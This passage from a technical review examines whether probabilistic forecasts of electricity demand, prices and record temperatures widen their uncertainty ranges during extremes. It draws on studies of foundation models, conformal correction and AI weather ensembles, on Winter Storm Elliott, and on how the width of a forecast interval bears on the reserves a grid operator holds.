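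Comparing several weather forecasts is one way to get a warning of errors in them. De Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey (2026) did this for French national demand in 2023 and 2024 in *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models*. They used a Bayesian model that updates its coefficients as new data arrive. Its predictive variance is a fixed noise term plus a term for uncertainty about the coefficients. They ran this model with each of three weather forecasts, then used a second model to predict the size of the errors from the temperature, the calendar and the Bayesian model's standard deviation.

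Combining the three weather forecasts made the pinball loss for the 99% quantile 11% lower than for the Bayesian model using a single weather forecast. The loss was 17% lower when the second model also used the disagreement among the three demand forecasts. Adding differences between the three Bayesian standard deviations did not improve the tails further. De Vilmarest and colleagues think this is because those standard deviations change less over time. In this test, disagreement about the weather gave useful warning beyond the Bayesian model's parameter uncertainty. They judge the forecasts well calibrated overall, but do not report interval coverage or width for heatwaves or cold snaps.

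Post-hoc intervals built from an operator's real forecasts can automatically include weather errors. *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* (2026) builds such intervals for New York's day-ahead demand forecasts. One set of nominal 90% intervals covered 83.3% of outcomes in 2016 and 93.4% in 2019, so including weather errors did not keep coverage steady.

### Foundation models and a hybrid network in Texas

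*Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (Za'ter and Hodge, 2026) tested foundation models on Texas demand from 2017 and 2018. Without training on Texas data, the models had average day-ahead errors of about 8% to 12% of peak demand, which Za'ter and Hodge consider far too high for grid operations. Training on a year of local data reduced the errors to about 3%.

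Newer models need less local training. *FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 54 energy datasets. XGBoost, a widely used tree-based method, was trained on each dataset's full history. Chronos-2 had no task-specific training and still had a lower median error.

Za'ter and Hodge also scored the models' predictive distributions. Chronos-Bolt, an earlier model in the Chronos family, had the best average CRPS for demand, at 1.72%, compared with 1.76% for the best transformer trained from scratch and 2.11% for an LSTM. Chronos-Bolt also did best in their calibration plots, while the LSTM was overconfident. Za'ter and Hodge do not report the coverage or width of the prediction intervals, or give separate results for extreme days.

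The models in this part of the study received only past demand. Before the first day of a heatwave, such a model has no information that the next day will be hotter, unless demand has already started to rise. Its intervals could be well calibrated on average and still not widen before the heatwave.

Weather inputs don't guarantee good intervals either. In *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026), foundation models' nominal 80% intervals covered close to 80% of outcomes, with an average width of about 17 kWh. Intervals from a deep network with weather inputs covered only 71%.

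Abubakkar and colleagues tested their hybrid network on more recent Texas weather, including the Arctic outbreak of January 2024 and the heat dome of that summer. They report only point errors, and they pool 142 extreme events without separate results for the outbreak and the heat dome. The root mean squared error was 812 MW over the whole test and 1,587 MW in the extreme events. If the errors are normally distributed, a fixed-width interval that covers 90% of all hours would cover about 60% of these events.

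The hybrid network takes a weighted average of forecasts from two different networks. In the extreme events, the two networks had average errors of 3.48% and 2.61%, and the combined forecast had an average error of 2.07%, so the networks must have made partly different mistakes. Abubakkar and colleagues do not report whether the two forecasts differed more before extreme events than before ordinary hours. That comparison would take little extra work and would test whether epistemic uncertainty rises. It would still leave out most weather forecast errors, because the hybrid network predicts only the next hour from recent observations.

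### Learning from a few similar days

Hu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change*, try to make better use of the few extreme days on record. Their model, AdaCNP, is a *conditional neural process*, a network that takes a set of past examples along with the new day's inputs. The standard version gives every example the same weight, while AdaCNP gives more weight to similar days:

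1. Encode each past day's inputs and demand as a vector.
2. Score how similar each past day's inputs are to the new day's.
3. Convert the scores $s_i$ into weights $w_i = e^{s_i/\tau} / \sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}$ and take the weighted average of the vectors. The setting $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour the most similar days.
4. Use this average and the new day's inputs to output a mean and a variance for each of the next 24 hours.

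The weights add up to one and depend only on the differences between scores. With $\tau = 1$, two past days with scores of 10 and 9 get weights of 73% and 27%. Two days with scores of −10 and −11 get the same weights, although neither resembles the new day. The averaging step therefore loses the information that no past day is a good match. Weighted conformal prediction, by contrast, gives an infinite interval when there are too few comparable days. AdaCNP could still learn to widen its intervals from the new day's inputs in step 4, but nothing in its design ensures this. It also uses a single set of parameters, so it has no separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

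Hu and colleagues used eight years of PJM data and a North American utility's records from 1985 to 1992. They call a day extreme if its demand curve is unusually different from the curves of the seven days before and after it. This definition selects days by their outcome, which creates the forecaster's dilemma described earlier. It could also include a holiday in mild weather and leave out a day in the middle of a long heatwave.

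The gains were small. On PJM, AdaCNP's mean squared error was 4% lower than the standard version's. The paper claims a 22% improvement over the strongest alternative on the utility's data, but its table lists errors of 0.10 and 0.11, a difference of 9%, or at most about 17% allowing for rounding. The negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a forecast gives higher probability to what happened, improved by 0.03 on PJM. For a normal distribution, making both the errors and the stated standard deviation 3% smaller would produce the same gain.

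The paper does not report coverage or average width. In its charts of a few extreme days, AdaCNP's bands are narrower than those of the alternatives, and Hu and colleagues call AdaCNP's bands "appropriately tight". Narrow bands are right if the forecasts are accurate enough, but a few days can't establish that. Without the widths on ordinary days, the charts also don't show whether AdaCNP's uncertainty rises in extreme conditions.

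### Average coverage and price spikes in Britain

*Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (Agrawal and O'Sullivan, 2026) reports both coverage and interval width, but for prices instead of demand. The forecasts cover hourly prices in Britain's day-ahead auction throughout 2025. The models used only information available before bidding closed at 9:20 the previous morning, including forecasts of demand and wind power.

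Agrawal and O'Sullivan use only non-Bayesian models, including an LSTM with quantile outputs and a *quantile regression forest*. The forest uses decision trees to find similar hours in the past year and takes its quantiles from the prices in those hours. They compare two ways to improve on the LSTM's intervals. The first is a rolling conformal correction, which shifts all the lower ends by one amount and all the upper ends by another, based on errors from the previous 60 days. The second combines the quantiles of the LSTM, the forest and a simpler regression model, using weights refitted every week.

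The table gives results for nominal 90% intervals. Widths are in pounds per megawatt-hour, and a lower interval score is better.

| Method | Coverage, all hours | Average width | Hours above £200 covered, out of 52 | Interval score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 89.5% | 32.5 | 6 | 51.2 |
| LSTM with conformal correction | 90.0% | 34.1 | 10 | 51.7 |
| Forest | 91.7% | 36.6 | 37 | 47.8 |
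| Combination of three models | 90.0% | 32.8 | 34 | 44.1 |

The conformal correction brought average coverage to 90%, but the intervals still missed 42 of the 52 most expensive hours. The combination covered 34 of them with intervals hardly wider on average than the LSTM's. The simpler regression model alone had 89.3% coverage overall but covered only three of the 52 hours.

Because these hours are selected by price, even an ideal forecaster would probably cover fewer than 90% of them. But the combination also has a better interval score, which is calculated over every hour of the year. The conformal correction made this score slightly worse.

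The forest did well because past spikes stay in its distribution and can reappear in the forecast for a similar hour. However, it cannot forecast a price higher than any in its training window. The highest price rose from £430 in 2024 to £620 in 2025, so the forest could not have forecast the new record. Its success is therefore limited to rare events with precedents in the training data.

The LSTM's intervals did widen during one expensive week in January 2025, to an average width of £46.0, compared with £51.2 for the combination. But they covered only 4 of the 13 hours when the price was above £150, while the combination's covered 11. The LSTM forecast averaged the quantiles of three networks with different random starts. This discards the disagreement between the networks, so the study doesn't show whether that disagreement would have given a warning.

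Conformal correction helped much more in *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers*, where an online version raised coverage from 63% to 87% on one task. The original intervals were too narrow under all conditions, so widening them generally was appropriate. The paper also tested separate corrections for calm, active and volatile computer use at the time of the forecast. At five-minute resolution, a single correction gave coverage between 87% and 94% across the three conditions, while separate corrections gave about 88% in each. The weak result for British prices is therefore evidence against using one correction for all hours, but other post-hoc methods may still work.

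A forecaster can always reduce misses at the high end by raising the upper end of every interval, so it matters that the combination's intervals were only slightly wider on average than the LSTM's. Hong and Lee (2026), in *Reliable Grid Forecasting*, found a similar problem in California, which they call "fake safety". Training a network on several quantiles reduced its large underestimates but raised its average overestimate of demand from 109 to 1,862 MW.

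Price spikes also differ from demand peaks. The price depends on the most expensive power station needed, so when spare supply is tight, a small change in wind or demand can change the price sharply. A spike can therefore happen on a mild day with little wind. Demand usually changes more gradually with temperature, and the number of appliances limits how high it can go, so a smooth model such as the LSTM may do less badly on demand peaks than on price spikes. The 52 hours also come from far fewer episodes, concentrated in January, so the coverage figures are uncertain even for prices.

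## AI weather ensembles on record-breaking heat and cold

Weather provides many more cases than electricity demand for testing forecasts in unfamiliar conditions. A power grid may have only 15 heatwaves and cold snaps in two years, but a global weather model forecasts conditions at hundreds of thousands of places on land, and each year many of them break a local record. In 2022, AI systems that output a range of possible temperatures captured record heat better than the leading physics-based system, at least when researchers checked both against that system's own analysis of the weather or against observations from weather stations. The studies do not show how much of that success came from epistemic uncertainty.

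### Point forecasts that fall short of the record

The dispute began with *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Each AI model outputs a single number for each place and time. HRES simulates the atmosphere from the laws of physics. The paper defined a record as any value outside the 1979–2017 range for the same place and calendar month in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on which the AI models had trained. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records and 32,991 cold records, with each place and time counted separately.

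The AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES across all weather, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking events at nearly all lead times. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, by an amount that grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models have an "implicit cap" near the most extreme value in their training data. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, where Zhang works, co-author Sebastian Engelke concluded that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events (KIT, 2026).

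A cap would also be a serious problem for prediction intervals, because if every forecast in an ensemble stops near the old record, no interval built from those forecasts can contain a much higher temperature.

Forecasts can fall further short on more extreme days even if nothing caps the temperatures a model can predict. These AI models learn by minimising squared error, so they forecast the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose the correct distribution for tomorrow's temperature is normal, with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the old record is 40°C. The ideal mean forecast is 38°C. On days that break the record, the temperature averages 41.1°C, so the forecast is 3.1°C too low on average. On days above 42°C, the temperature averages 42.7°C, and the average shortfall is 4.7°C. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that, for a given state of knowledge, even an ideal mean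 forecast underpredicts the outcomes above a threshold, and raising the threshold never shrinks the average shortfall.

HRES is a single simulation rather than an average, so it keeps more of the variability of real weather. It can overshoot or miss an extreme, and a test restricted to record days excludes its overshoots on other days.

Zhang and colleagues ran two checks for this problem, known as the forecaster's dilemma. One counted false alarms as well as misses. The other used only cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES did better in both. The second result is stronger evidence of a real weakness in the AI models because selection by outcome can't explain it.

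However, Van Velthoven and colleagues ran a similar check on a coarser grid and found that which model forecast heat more accurately depended on the dataset used as the truth. Against ERA5, the typical error was 1.07°C for GraphCast and 1.31°C for HRES. Against the analysis that HRES starts from, it was 1.09°C for GraphCast and 0.90°C for HRES.

A forecast can be too mild and still be informative. If a model forecasts 38°C whenever 41°C is coming, a user can learn to add 3°C. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) used the same method to convert each model's point forecasts into distributions. At each place, the method fits a distribution of outcomes for each forecast value, requiring only that a higher forecast never leads to a lower distribution. After this conversion, GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative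 about extremes in most settings, including at thresholds set by historical records.

This shows that the forecasts contained the information, but not that a forecaster could have used it at the time. Biegert and colleagues fitted the distributions to the same 2020 data they used to score them, so the fit already included the outcomes. A forecaster would have to learn the correction from earlier years, which contain few or no comparable records.

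Zhang and colleagues expect AI models that forecast a whole distribution to have similar trouble, because they learn from the same historical data. According to Physics World, the team is now testing such models. Two groups published their own tests in October 2026.

### How the ensembles produce their spread

An *ensemble* is a set of forecasts, called *members*, for the same place and time. The spread of the members represents the uncertainty. ECMWF's physics-based IFS ensemble runs a simulation 50 times with small changes, including to the starting state. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, small differences grow into different weather within days. AI ensembles produce their spread in other ways.

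| Ensemble | Why its members differ |
| --- | --- |
| GenCast and its operational version, WeatherGen | Diffusion: the network turns a different sample of random noise into each forecast, step by step |
| ArchesWeatherGen | One part forecasts the average weather, and another turns random noise into a departure from it |
| WeatherNext 2 | Random perturbations, whose effects the network learns in training, plus several separately trained networks |
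| U-Cast | Monte Carlo dropout, plus several separately trained networks |

U-Cast uses the same two techniques that Debnath and Mia tested on electricity demand, but its dropout spread has a different meaning because of how the network learned. Its final stage of training minimises the CRPS, which has a third form besides those given earlier:

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|.$$

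Here $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast and $y$ is the outcome. The first term penalises the members' distance from the outcome, and the second rewards spread among the members. Suppose the temperature will be either 30°C or 34°C with equal probability. An ensemble whose members all forecast 32°C scores 2. An ensemble whose members are split evenly between 30°C and 34°C scores 2 − 1 = 1, which is better.

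Training on the CRPS pushes the dropout spread towards the full uncertainty about the weather, most of which would remain even if the network were exactly right. WeatherNext 2 trains on the same kind of score. In ordinary Monte Carlo dropout, the training loss doesn't compare the runs with one another. Not all of the spread among U-Cast's members is epistemic, though it may still be an excellent guide to forecast errors.

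### Missed records and false alarms in 2022

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen with the IFS ensemble over land in 2022, at lead times from 12 to 120 hours. They defined a record as a temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour of the day, so an exceptionally warm January night could count. They checked the forecasts against the analysis from which HRES starts.

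They also tested the IFS ensemble with a post-hoc correction called *ensemble model output statistics* (EMOS), a type of correction that several weather services use. EMOS replaces the ensemble with a normal distribution whose mean and variance are

$$\mu = a + b\,m + \text{seasonal terms}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \gamma + \delta s^2,$$

where $m$ and $s^2$ are the mean and variance of the members. Wessel and colleagues estimated the coefficients from the forecast errors of 2018 and 2019, separately for each place and lead time. The width of the interval still depends on how much the members disagree. If $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are both 1, a standard deviation of 1°C among the members becomes 1.4°C, and one of 3°C becomes 3.2°C. EMOS is thus another post-hoc method that can react to unusual weather, provided that the ensemble does.

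The table shows how well the forecasts predicted record heat. The miss rate is the share of records that lay above every ensemble member, and the range shown spans the lead times. The other two columns are for forecasts three days ahead. An occurrence ratio above 1 means the forecasts understated the risk. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurred and 0 if not.

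| Ensemble | Miss rate | Occurrence ratio | Reduction in Brier score relative to IFS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFS | 39–45% | 1.48 | – |
| IFS with EMOS | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | about 0.95 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 | 24% |

EMOS does as well as WeatherNext 2 on miss rate, but its forecasts implied about 139 records for every 100 that happened. Wessel and colleagues think it overpredicts records because the tails of the normal distribution are too heavy for record temperatures. The Brier score, unlike the miss rate, counts these false alarms, and on that measure EMOS improved a little over half as much as WeatherNext 2.

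Even a perfect ensemble would miss some records. With 50 members, the outcome is equally likely to take any of 51 places in the ranking, so it lies above every member about 2% of the time. The share is higher among heat records because they are selected for being hot. Suppose a record lies 3.3 standard deviations above the local average, forecast errors are 30% as large as the ordinary variation in temperature, and both temperatures and errors are normally distributed. A perfect 50-member ensemble would then miss about 12% of such records. Miss rates of 9–17% are therefore not in themselves evidence that WeatherNext 2's range is too narrow.

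Its occurrence ratio is close to 1, which is better evidence that the range is about right, although errors in different places could cancel out. Both AI ensembles also passed the severity check for tail calibration.

The IFS ensemble was generally too narrow. Its spread was 65–70% of its typical error at short lead times and rose to about 88% after five days. London's record heat on 19 July 2022 shows how this can mislead a user. Four and a half days ahead, the IFS and AI ensembles gave similar forecasts. As the day approached, the IFS members converged on temperatures that were too low, and at 36 and 12 hours ahead the actual temperature was above all of them. The AI ensembles, especially WeatherGen, still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one. In Brussels, however, the AI ensembles initially forecast temperatures that were too high.

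The results are less reassuring at individual weather stations. Wessel and colleagues compared the forecasts with measurements at 5,778 stations. The AI ensembles again had better Brier scores for records than the IFS ensemble, but 50–52% of station records were higher than every AI member's forecast, compared with 62–63% for the IFS. One likely reason is that the forecasts describe grid cells up to about 28 km across, while a station in a valley or a city can be much hotter than its surroundings. A demand forecaster would therefore need to correct the raw range for local conditions before using it for a single station.

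### Records broken by a wide margin

A record can be broken by a tenth of a degree or by several degrees. Van Velthoven and colleagues graded the records of 2022 by *depth*, the margin by which they broke the old record divided by the year-to-year standard deviation of that month's extremes. If a location's July record is 38°C and the standard deviation of its July maximum is 1.5°C, a new record of 41°C has a depth of 2.

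They tested WeatherNext 2, U-Cast, ArchesWeatherGen and GenCast-mini, a smaller version of GenCast that needs less compute, at lead times from two to ten days. The main score was the threshold-weighted CRPS, calculated over all days with the chosen depth as the threshold. They used ERA5 as the ground truth.

All four AI ensembles beat the IFS ensemble on heat and cold records. Two days ahead, their scores at the old record were 18–34% better for heat and 34–41% better for cold. Ten days ahead, the gains shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. Results for wind were weaker. GenCast-mini was 29% worse than the IFS two days ahead, and ten days ahead U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were slightly worse than the IFS for the most extreme records.

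For heat, the AI ensembles' advantage grew with depth. At a depth of 2, their scores were 55–62% better two days ahead. This is weak evidence that their ranges extend well into unprecedented heat, because only 28 of the year's 5,129 heat records were that deep, neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave, and most of the gain came from days without such a record. The IFS ensemble's probabilities implied about eight times as many deep heat records as happened, an occurrence ratio of 0.12. The AI ensembles were closer, but two of them forecast more than twice as many as happened, and the other two forecast about a third too few.

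Over the 28 cases alone, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than the IFS's, and GenCast-mini's was 20% worse. Such a comparison favors an ensemble that forecasts too many extremes, so it doesn't prove that the IFS handles extreme heat better. Fewer false alarms are also a benefit. But the improvement at this depth is poor evidence that an AI ensemble's range will contain the next exceptional heatwave.

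The evidence for cold is stronger. In forecasts made two days ahead for the 203 cases at a depth of 2, all four AI ensembles had better threshold-weighted scores than the IFS ensemble. WeatherNext 2's average was 0.38°C, about half the IFS ensemble's 0.74°C.

### Which dataset counts as the truth

The IFS ensemble forecast too few heat records in one study and far too many deep ones in the other. The studies looked at different events and judged the forecasts against different estimates of the actual weather. Most places on land have no weather station, so researchers usually treat an *analysis*, a model's best reconstruction from the available observations, as the truth. Wessel and colleagues used the HRES analysis for their main results, and Van Velthoven and colleagues used ERA5.

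ERA5 and the HRES analysis often differ on whether a record occurred. By Wessel and colleagues' definition, ERA5 contained 622,799 cases of record heat in 2022 and the HRES analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 cases were in both.

The dataset used to measure forecast errors can reverse a ranking. Van Velthoven and colleagues scored forecasts of the same set of 2020 heat records against two datasets. Against ERA5, GraphCast's typical error was 1.42°C and HRES's was 2.27°C. Against the HRES analysis, GraphCast's was 1.40°C and HRES's was 0.87°C. Zhang and colleagues' main comparison scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own analysis, a common practice that gives each model the dataset that suits it. HRES also did better when they tested versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the HRES analysis. For the size of wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either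 dataset, so that part of Zhang and colleagues' finding holds up better.

The AI ensembles' scores also depend on the dataset used to verify them. WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen were trained on the HRES analysis in their final training stage. When Wessel and colleagues scored them against ERA5 instead, much of their advantage disappeared, and the IFS ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. A version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 showed the opposite pattern. The AI ensembles scored better against station measurements, which help settle the comparison because neither WeatherNext 2 nor WeatherGen was trained on them directly.

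Van Velthoven and colleagues note that their test may penalise the IFS ensemble because ERA5 sets the record levels. If the IFS model's climate is slightly warmer than ERA5's in some region, it will forecast too many heat records there even when it predicts the weather well. When they used the HRES analysis as the truth, three of the four AI ensembles generally did worse than the IFS at the old heat record, although they mostly did better at thresholds further above it.

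Demand forecasters do not have this problem with their outcomes, because consumption is metered, but they can still have it with their inputs. If a demand model is trained on ERA5 temperatures and then run on a forecast tuned to the HRES analysis, the forecast temperatures may differ slightly from those it was trained on, and the difference could be largest when demand is most sensitive to temperature.

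### Coverage on hot days

Asch and colleagues measured the coverage of 90% intervals in their June 2026 study, which used the padding rule described earlier. They tested GenCast, ECMWF's AI ensemble AIFS-ENS, and NeuralGCM, which combines a physical simulation with learned components. The test covered 2022 to 2024, mainly at a lead time of five days. They counted a day as extreme if the actual value exceeded the 95th percentile for that place and date.

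The original intervals covered extremes less often than ordinary weather for all three models and for both temperature and precipitation. Online conformal prediction brought coverage over all days to almost exactly 90% on average. Coverage of extremes also rose, though not to 90%, and the gain for precipitation was very small. The correction barely changed the CRPS, so the better coverage did not come from making every interval needlessly wide.

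Part of the drop in coverage on extremes comes from how the study selected them. Suppose forecast errors have half the standard deviation of temperature itself and everything is normally distributed. A perfect forecaster's 90% intervals would then cover only about 76% of the hottest 5% of days. Coverage below 90% on these days therefore does not by itself show that the intervals were too narrow for the information available. The improvement after correction is easier to interpret, because in most cases the original intervals were also too narrow over all days.

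The padding widens the prediction interval equally at both ends, but on unusually hot days, the temperatures that fall outside the interval are mostly above it. Asch and colleagues suggest correcting each end separately, which would help if an ensemble regularly underestimates high temperatures.

### Epistemic uncertainty and local records

Forecasts of record heat can be good without estimating epistemic uncertainty. GenCast and WeatherGen each generate all their members with one trained network, so their whole spread is within-model variance in the formula from the beginning, with no contribution from disagreement between networks. WeatherGen's occurrence ratio for records was nevertheless about 0.95. A network can apparently learn from past weather how wide its forecast range should be, even for temperatures that a place has not had before.

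WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast each contain several networks, so researchers could use the same formula to separate out the epistemic part of their uncertainty. If that part responds to unfamiliar weather, it should be larger before records than before ordinary days, and largest before records broken by a wide margin. Neither October study reports this split. The ensembles also differ in design, training data and starting states, so comparing single-network systems with multi-network ones would not answer the question either.

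A local record may also be partly familiar to a global AI model from other places. London first reached 40°C in July 2022, but that temperature is ordinary in Seville. Because the model uses the same network everywhere, it can apply some of what it learns about such heat in southern Spain to England. Sun and colleagues found this kind of transfer between ocean basins in their cyclone experiments. Zhang and colleagues count any value outside the training range for its place and month as out of distribution. This rule is clear but ignores what the model learned from other places. Conversely, Van Velthoven and colleagues note that an unfamiliar state of the atmosphere need not break any record.

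Some of the records may have had local precedents in the training data. Wessel and colleagues defined records against the years up to 2017, but the version of WeatherNext 2 that produced the 2022 forecasts was trained on data through 2021. If a place broke its pre-2018 heat record in 2019 and again in 2022, the 2022 heat would count as record-breaking even though the training data already included similar heat there.

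Debnath and Mia trained a separate network for each grid, so their network for Great Britain had no examples of how demand in Spain responds to 40°C. Spanish examples might not have helped much anyway, because far more Spanish homes have air conditioning. Hot air follows the same physics in both countries, but people use electricity differently. The AI ensembles' success with local temperature records is therefore an optimistic guide to how a demand network will do in its first 40°C heatwave.

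## When a wider interval makes a power grid safer

A wider interval makes a grid safer if it leads the operator to do something useful in time, such as starting another power station. Winter Storm Elliott, which crossed the eastern United States in December 2022, suggests that a wider interval may not always help much. The grid operator PJM underestimated peak demand by about 9 GW on two consecutive days, but it had scheduled far more spare capacity than that. The emergency came mainly from power stations that failed in the cold.

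### Winter Storm Elliott

According to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023), the forecasting team warned the control room on 19 December that unusual weather was coming. On 22 December, the staff raised their forecast of the next day's peak from 124,600 MW to about 127,000 MW. Demand on 23 December peaked at 136,010 MW, 9,042 MW above the final forecast.

PJM's forecasting models were trained on data from mid-2019 to mid-2022, which included no cold this severe. Temperatures across the region fell by 29°F (16°C) in 12 hours; the previous record was 22°F (12°C), according to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Frequently Asked Questions* (2023). The storm also came at the start of the Christmas weekend, when demand is usually low. Demand itself was not extreme, since PJM had met higher winter peaks in 2014 and 2015. A model trained on ten years of data would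 have had examples of severe cold, though perhaps none at Christmas.

On the morning of 23 December, demand ran below the forecast. The staff attributed this to the holiday and expected the effect to last. They forecast a peak of 121,723 MW for 24 December, but the actual peak was 131,113 MW. A presentation by the economist Paul Sotkiewicz lists an even lower forecast of the next morning's peak, made at 05:45 on 23 December, which was 8.62% too low. The staff's judgement had improved the first day's forecast, but they made a similar mistake to the models when forecasting the second.

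Other grids also underestimated demand. *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), by the federal regulator FERC and NERC, which sets North American reliability standards, examined eight grid operators' forecasts of peak demand on 23 and 24 December, made one, two, three and four days ahead. Only 8 of the 64 forecasts were too high. The average error was 11.25% for 23 December and 8.51% for 24 December.

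Some operators reran their forecasts afterwards with corrected temperatures, and the forecasts were still wrong, so errors in the weather forecast explain only part of the miss. Much of the remaining error was probably epistemic, because most of the operators' models had only three years of data and few comparable days to learn from. A Bayesian model or an ensemble might still not have given a warning, since networks trained on the same short record could all have made the same mistake.

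The interval would also have had to widen a lot. In the earlier example of a PJM-sized grid, the upper end of a 90% interval is 3.7 GW above the forecast on an ordinary day. For it to reach 9.0 GW, the epistemic standard deviation would have to rise from 1 GW to about 5.1 GW.

Generator failures were a larger problem than the error in forecast demand, and even a perfect demand interval would not have covered them. PJM began 23 December with about 158,000 MW of available capacity, 31,000 MW more than the forecast peak. Its operators had scheduled extra because they did not trust the forecast. The demand error used up less than a third of this margin. But by the next morning about 47,000 MW of generation was unavailable, and in 92% of cases PJM learned of a failure less than an hour beforehand or only after it had happened.

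FERC and NERC count 90,500 MW of unplanned generation losses across the eastern grid at the worst point. Several operators in the Southeast cut power to customers at different times, totaling more than 5,400 MW. PJM did not cut off any customers, but it told transmission companies to be ready to do so.

Three years later, on 15 December 2025, PJM met almost the same demand, a peak of 136,467 MW, without an emergency on that scale. PJM's *Cold Weather Operations* (2026) lists demand forecasting and colder-than-expected weather among the challenges, but reports enough generation to cover demand, reserves and exports.

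An earlier warning during Elliott could still have helped. About 3,000 MW of slow-starting generation was no longer an option by the evening of 23 December. Another 1,692 MW was under maintenance that PJM could interrupt only with 72 hours' notice. PJM also didn't call on customers who needed two hours' notice to cut their consumption, because their response would have come after the evening peak. The next morning, PJM expected 3,186 MW from this group. But on 23 December, customers on shorter notice had delivered only about 1,100 of the 4,336 MW PJM expected, and at that rate the slower group would have added about 800 MW.

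### From width to reserve

Suppose that each megawatt-hour of unused reserve costs $20 and each megawatt-hour of shortage costs $5,000. Planning for 1 MW more demand wastes $20 in an hour when nobody needs it, and saves $5,000 in an hour when demand would otherwise exceed supply. If $F(q)$ is the probability that demand is at most $q$, the expected waste and saving are equal when

$$20\,F(q) = 5{,}000\,(1-F(q)), \qquad F(q) = \frac{5{,}000}{5{,}020} \approx 0.996.$$

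The cheapest plan therefore covers demand up to its 99.6% quantile. The cost it minimizes is the pinball loss from earlier, with $\alpha$ = 0.996, scaled to money.

The upper end of a 90% interval is only the 95% quantile. At that level, one more megawatt costs an expected $19 and saves an expected $250. Stopping there would make sense if a shortage cost $380 per megawatt-hour, but it costs $5,000.

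For the example grid, normal distributions give the following reserves above the central forecast:

| Conditions | Standard deviation (GW) | 95% quantile (GW) | 99.6% quantile (GW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary day | 2.24 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| Heatwave | 3.61 | 5.9 | 9.6 |

If the interval fails to widen in a heatwave, the operator holds 5.9 GW of reserve when it needs 9.6 GW. The extra 3.6 GW would cost about $73,000 an hour but prevent shortages with an expected cost of about $355,000, a net gain of roughly $280,000 an hour.

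Holding 9.6 GW all year would lose money overall, however. On ordinary days the extra reserve costs about $59,000 an hour more than it saves. If heatwaves make up 5% of hours, the operator gains about $120 million a year during heatwaves and loses about $490 million during the rest of the year. The prices are invented, but the comparison shows why an interval is worth more if its width changes with the conditions.

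The 99.6% quantile is hard to check because demand should exceed it in about 35 hours a year, and in only about six of the 1,400 extreme hours in a typical two-year test. Debnath and Mia suggest using their network's intervals to set reserves, but its highest output is the 95% quantile. Estimating the 99.6% quantile from that requires assuming a shape for the tail, such as the normal distribution used here or the Pareto distribution described earlier.

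Coverage of the whole interval can also hide the errors that cause shortages, because it counts demand above the interval the same as demand below it. Past errors can skew the interval toward low demand when the danger is high demand. PJM's holiday forecasts had more often been too high than too low, so an interval fitted to each side of those errors would have extended further below the Elliott forecast than above it. An operator that uses the upper end to set reserves needs to check that end separately.

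A reserve calculation should also cover power-station failures, because severe cold increases both demand and failures. Suppose the standard deviation is 4 GW for the demand error and 6 GW for unexpected failures. If the two are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of 7.2 GW, and its 99.6% quantile is 19 GW above the average. If their correlation is 0.6, these figures rise to 9.0 GW and 24 GW. An operator that wrongly assumed independence would then hold 5 GW too little reserve, even if the demand forecaster's estimate of 4 GW was exactly right.

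### What operators do now

ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, already sets some of its reserves by simulating forecast errors and power-station failures together. Mago (2025), in *Recommendation regarding 2026 ERCOT Methodologies for Determining Minimum Ancillary Service Requirement*, describes the method for two types of reserve that can respond within 10 and 30 minutes:

1. Collect past errors in forecasts of *net load*, which is demand minus wind and solar generation, made six hours and 30 minutes ahead. Also collect the power-station failures that accumulated over six hours.
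2. Simulate many combinations of these errors and failures, with a partial credit for spare capacity that was usually available in the past.
3. Increase the reserve until the simulated operating reserves fall below a set minimum only once in ten years. The minimum is at least 3,000 MW, the level at which ERCOT declares a "Watch".
4. Publish a requirement for each hour of the day in each month of the year.

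Texas regulators approved the method on 6 November 2025, according to ERCOT's *2026 Minimum Monthly Ancillary Service Requirements* (2025).

The output is a table of 288 minimum quantities for each type of reserve, one for each hour of the day in each month. The minimum for 5 pm in August is the same in a mild week as in a record heatwave. The table works much like a post-hoc interval calibrated by month and hour. ERCOT has postponed until 2027 its work on adjusting the quantities closer to the day. But it can already buy more reserve or order power stations to run if its staff see a higher risk, so actual reserves respond to conditions.

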